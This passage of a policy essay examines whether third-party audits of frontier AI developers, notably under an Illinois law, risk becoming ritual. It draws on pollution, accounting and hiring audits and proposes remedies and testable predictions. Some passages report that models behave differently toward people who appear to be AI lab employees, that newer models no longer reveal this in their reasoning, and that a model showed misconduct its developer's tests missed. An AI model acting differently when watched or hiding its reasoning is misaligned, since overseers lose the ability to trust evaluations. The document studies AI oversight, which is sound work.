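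| Bad findings trigger nothing | Plants' behavior in Gujarat, hiring audits in New York | Moderate | Mostly | No |
| Nobody re-tests the reviewer | Back-checks in Gujarat, combined with other changes | Strong for false reports, weak for ritual | Yes | Partly |

The European entry on timing is "partly" because a test before release can still come after the developer has trained the model and planned its launch. The argument's second claim is therefore largely true of Illinois and much less true of Europe.

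Audits paid for by the audited company produced false reports in Gujarat, yet the statistical studies suggest that such audits improved American companies' controls. Both findings can be true, because an audit can make a company prepare even if the auditor's published opinion is unreliable.

The evidence on whether it helps to check procedure also conflicts. The DNA laboratories followed their standard and learned little about when to distrust the software, whereas control audits, which also examine procedure, seem to have done some good. The difference may be that accountants know that comparing the ledger with the bank statement catches errors. Nobody has comparable evidence that holding a safety committee meeting makes a model safer.

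The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution only where punishment was likely, but the Department of Homeland Security wrote careful privacy assessments with little outside pressure. The Gujarat finding deserves more weight because it comes from an experiment with 473 plants, while the Homeland Security finding comes from a comparison of two departments. However, penalties also have a drawback, since companies that disclosed weak controls before restating their accounts fared worse than companies that restated without disclosing any.

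The evidence on timing varies by source. Participants in environmental assessments report that the assessments had more influence than the documents show, and no experiment has varied when an assessment starts.

### Reasons to expect more ritual in AI

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, but an Illinois auditor reports once a year. Even if the model stays the same, a developer can connect it to a new tool or loosen a filter, and customers are then using a different system from the one the auditor examined.

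The auditor may also have examined the wrong system. A developer runs many systems at once, including internal research models and versions customized for particular clients, and its flagship product may be the best controlled of them. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors can easily examine what is easiest to understand instead of what is most dangerous, much as Power's hospital auditor reads the minutes because he can't judge the surgery.

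A bad AI audit may never come to light. Researchers could study control audits because hundreds of companies later restated their accounts, but AI has no comparable routine event that exposes bad audits. A catastrophe could expose one, but catastrophes are rare and the law covers few companies. Suppose that good audits hold each company's yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1 percent and poor audits leave it at 2 percent. Six companies would then have a 55 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe if their audits were good, and a 30 percent chance if they were poor. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the audits were good. Smaller incidents are more common and would reveal more, provided developers disclose them.

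Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and an agency that refused a top rating could lose the business to a more compliant competitor. The penalties took about a decade to come and never threatened an agency's survival. Scholl was criticizing a plan to shield certified developers from some lawsuits. Illinois offers no such shield, so its developers have less to gain from a lenient auditor, but the delay between a badly done audit and any penalty could be just as long.

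Qualified auditors are scarce. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most people who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A shortage of scientists pushes audit firms toward work that generalists can do, mostly checking documents, and it also means that an auditor's next employer may be the company under review.

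Even a skilled tester may learn little about how a model behaves in ordinary use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several AI agents working together. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they appear to be dealing with. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people presented as AI lab employees. Krywko reports that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

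This resembles a plant that runs its pollution controls on the day of the audit, except that nobody at the company has to arrange it. Unannounced visits helped in Gujarat, and Chiodo proposes something similar for models. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen.

### Reasons to expect less

Frontier AI has very few developers, so a regulator could afford to repeat every audit instead of re-testing a random fifth of the readings. Re-testing is also easier in one respect, because a second tester can put the same questions to a stored copy of the same model as often as necessary, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day. However, in such a small market, an audit firm with three frontier clients would lose a third of that business if it offended one of them.

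Public attention should help too. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, and that about three-quarters of Californians surveyed wanted the government to require tests of advanced models. Like the small shareholders of Oldham, these people want to read the findings. A developer that buys a clean report also risks having an employee or journalist expose it. But attention also makes an honest bad report more damaging to the developer, and it may have faded by the time the first Illinois reports appear.

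Unlike the polluters in Gujarat, some AI developers have asked for scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access. Google has gone further in one respect. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google's own researchers, the company cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Such steps are better evidence of good faith than a pledge, but they are voluntary, so a company can stop when a finding becomes inconvenient.

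The companies also have a say in the rules. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a paper by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper raises the danger of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford to meet and newcomers can't. The paper also observes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, which are the center's main concern.

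This kind of capture can happen before anyone hires an auditor. If developers persuade a legislature to define the audit narrowly, even an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no ties to the company will examine the wrong thing. New York's hiring law is a plausible example, since lobbying appears to have narrowed its definition of a covered tool.

The older evidence carries over best to compliance audits like those in Illinois, which resemble control audits under Sarbanes-Oxley but have less agreement on standards and no restatements to expose mistakes. The evidence carries over less well to direct tests of models, which a second team can repeat. The main worry with these tests is whether they measure the right thing, and the Gujarat experiment has little bearing on that.

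### How much assurance an audit could give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level requires more time and access than the one below it.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can use | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of a system, and some internal information | Feasible now |
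| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to models' internal workings, plus logs, unredacted safety documents and wide staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough knowledge of systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

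They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception. This is a serious limit because the false reporting uncovered in the Gujarat experiment was deliberate.

An Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale. The auditor gets unredacted documents, as at AAL-2, but may have no right to test the model, though even an AAL-1 auditor does so. At AAL-2, the auditor also reruns a sample of the developer's tests to confirm that the developer carried them out as described, but an Illinois auditor could report full compliance without doing this.

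Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and to widen the audit when they find something troubling. This discretion, like that in the 2007 standard for control audits, could also help an auditor who wants to please a client. The assurance levels could also become a box to tick if a company advertises an AAL-2 audit merely because it supplied every document on the list.

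The proposal comes mainly from people who want more auditing. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, endorsed the Illinois bill. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies among AVERI's funders. Two of the paper's writers work for the underwriting company, which could benefit if insurers start requiring audits.

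### Remedies and the evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees, although the Gujarat experiment tested these only together with back-checks. Illinois could collect the fees from developers, set the auditor's pay and choose the auditor at random from an approved list. The fee would have to be high enough to attract scientists whom AI companies also want to hire. The list might also be very short. If the state had four qualified firms and two already worked for the developer, only two would be eligible. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors. Meanwhile, they want firms to disclose financial ties and auditors to wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry.

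Back-checks look especially promising because testers can repeat a model test cheaply. A second team could rerun a sample of the developer's tests on the released version. Hiding the questions from the developer, as in Google's pilot, would keep it from training its next model on them. But rerunning a test that is too easy would only repeat the reassuring result, so the second team should also run its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on GPT-6 Astra and found misconduct that OpenAI's test had not shown.

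An overseer of auditors would be useful mainly if it inspected their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. PCAOB inspections have found many deficient audits, but nobody has shown how much the inspections improve audits, and they seem to encourage longer audit files. Licensing alone would probably achieve less, since the auditors who invented pollution readings in Gujarat were also certified.

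California took a step in this direction in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed one law setting standards for organizations that employ AI evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have the Department of Commerce license the assessors of the largest developers. The Government Accountability Office would examine the assessors' independence and capacity every year, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by amuse on X that raises concerns about licensing bottlenecks.

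The evidence for fixing thresholds in advance is weaker. It comes mainly from the DNA laboratories, which rarely set error limits, and from OpenAI, which responded more strongly to the Astra risk for which it had published a limit. These cases are few, and companies may set limits only for risks they already take seriously. A developer that sets its own limit could also raise it after seeing the score. To prevent this, a legislature could require the developer to keep the limit that was in force when it began training the model.

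Someone must also be able to act when a model crosses the limit. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT paper, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports. Anthropic's draft federal bill would give the government one such tool but make it hard to use. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Department of Commerce. The department could block the model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

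The evidence for senior internal officers comes mostly from the comparison of two federal departments, which can't separate the officer's effect from other differences between the departments. Appointing such an officer is still an inexpensive remedy to try. The officer would need authority to hold a release and a way to report to someone outside the company. Without these, the job could become another visible structure of the kind Edelman described. An Illinois auditor must already assess whether a developer's safety staff have enough authority, and could do so by looking for cases where the staff delayed something.

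Publishing more helps only if someone can use what the company publishes, and job applicants in New York mostly could not. For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding come with the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A customer could then see that an audit from March does not cover the tools the developer added in June. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving full reports to regulators in some cases, which would remove part of the reason for secrecy. But publication makes a bad finding more damaging to the developer, so it would work better with an assigned auditor than with one the developer can replace.

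### Would a ritual audit still be useful?

A supporter of the Illinois law could accept much of this and still favor starting now. Even a dull compliance audit creates records, trains auditors and accustoms companies to inspection, all of which a later government can build on. Privacy assessments at Homeland Security did improve over several years as the department's guidance became more demanding. New York's law had been easy to ignore, but DLA Piper (2026) told employers that they might expect a new phase of stringent enforcement and advised them to inventory all their hiring software.

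This is a good objection to the claim that a weak audit law is worthless. But the pressure for stricter enforcement in New York came from the state comptroller's own checks and had little to do with the published audits. In Gujarat, the audit scheme ran for more than a decade before the experiment and accumulated largely unreliable readings. Records are useful to a later enforcer only if they are true and the enforcer can get them, and getting them in Illinois might take a lawsuit.

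Audit firms that only check documents may also develop the wrong kind of expertise. A clean report could reassure a judge or legislator who might otherwise have demanded something better. An audit with even a little independent testing would leave a much better foundation.

### What the first Illinois audits could show

The first reports will probably appear in late 2028 or 2029. A high pass rate would prove little, for the same reason a low rejection rate does. The following predictions are more informative.

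| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies make their frameworks less specific before the audits begin | Fewer numerical limits and firm promises in January 2028 than in December 2026 | As many or more |
| Preparation changes more than releases do | New safety posts and trial audits in 2027, but few releases that change after a report | A developer delays or restricts a model because of an audit finding |
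| Auditors mostly find faults in procedure | Reports of late reviews and missing approvals | Reports that a test was too easy or a limit too high |
| Audits are more favorable than independent checks | Government testers, embedded evaluators or employees reveal serious failures in areas the auditor had passed | Auditors report these failures first |

The prediction about independent checks is the most valuable because it comes closest to a back-check. The comparison is fair only where both reviewers looked at the same thing during the same period, such as whether a monitoring system worked as the framework promised. The prediction about frameworks is the easiest to test, since anyone can save the current versions. But companies could make their frameworks vaguer for other reasons, including the penalties already in California's law.

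Because there are so few companies, one or two surprising reports could be misleading, and several years of reports would be much better than one year's. If most developers kept precise limits and an auditor's criticism led even two of them to change a release, the argument from older regimes would look considerably weaker.

Congress could prevent the test. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on third-party audits. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft would undo most of the Illinois, California and New York laws, according to *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* by Wiblin, a sharp critic of the bill. Anthropic has promised to rewrite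 that part.

The FRONTIER Act could provide a better test than Illinois. Large developers would undergo yearly compliance audits. For the very largest developers, licensed assessors would also judge whether their frameworks would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low if followed. If assessors repeatedly found frameworks inadequate at companies whose compliance auditors had reported no problems, that would be direct evidence of means-ends decoupling.
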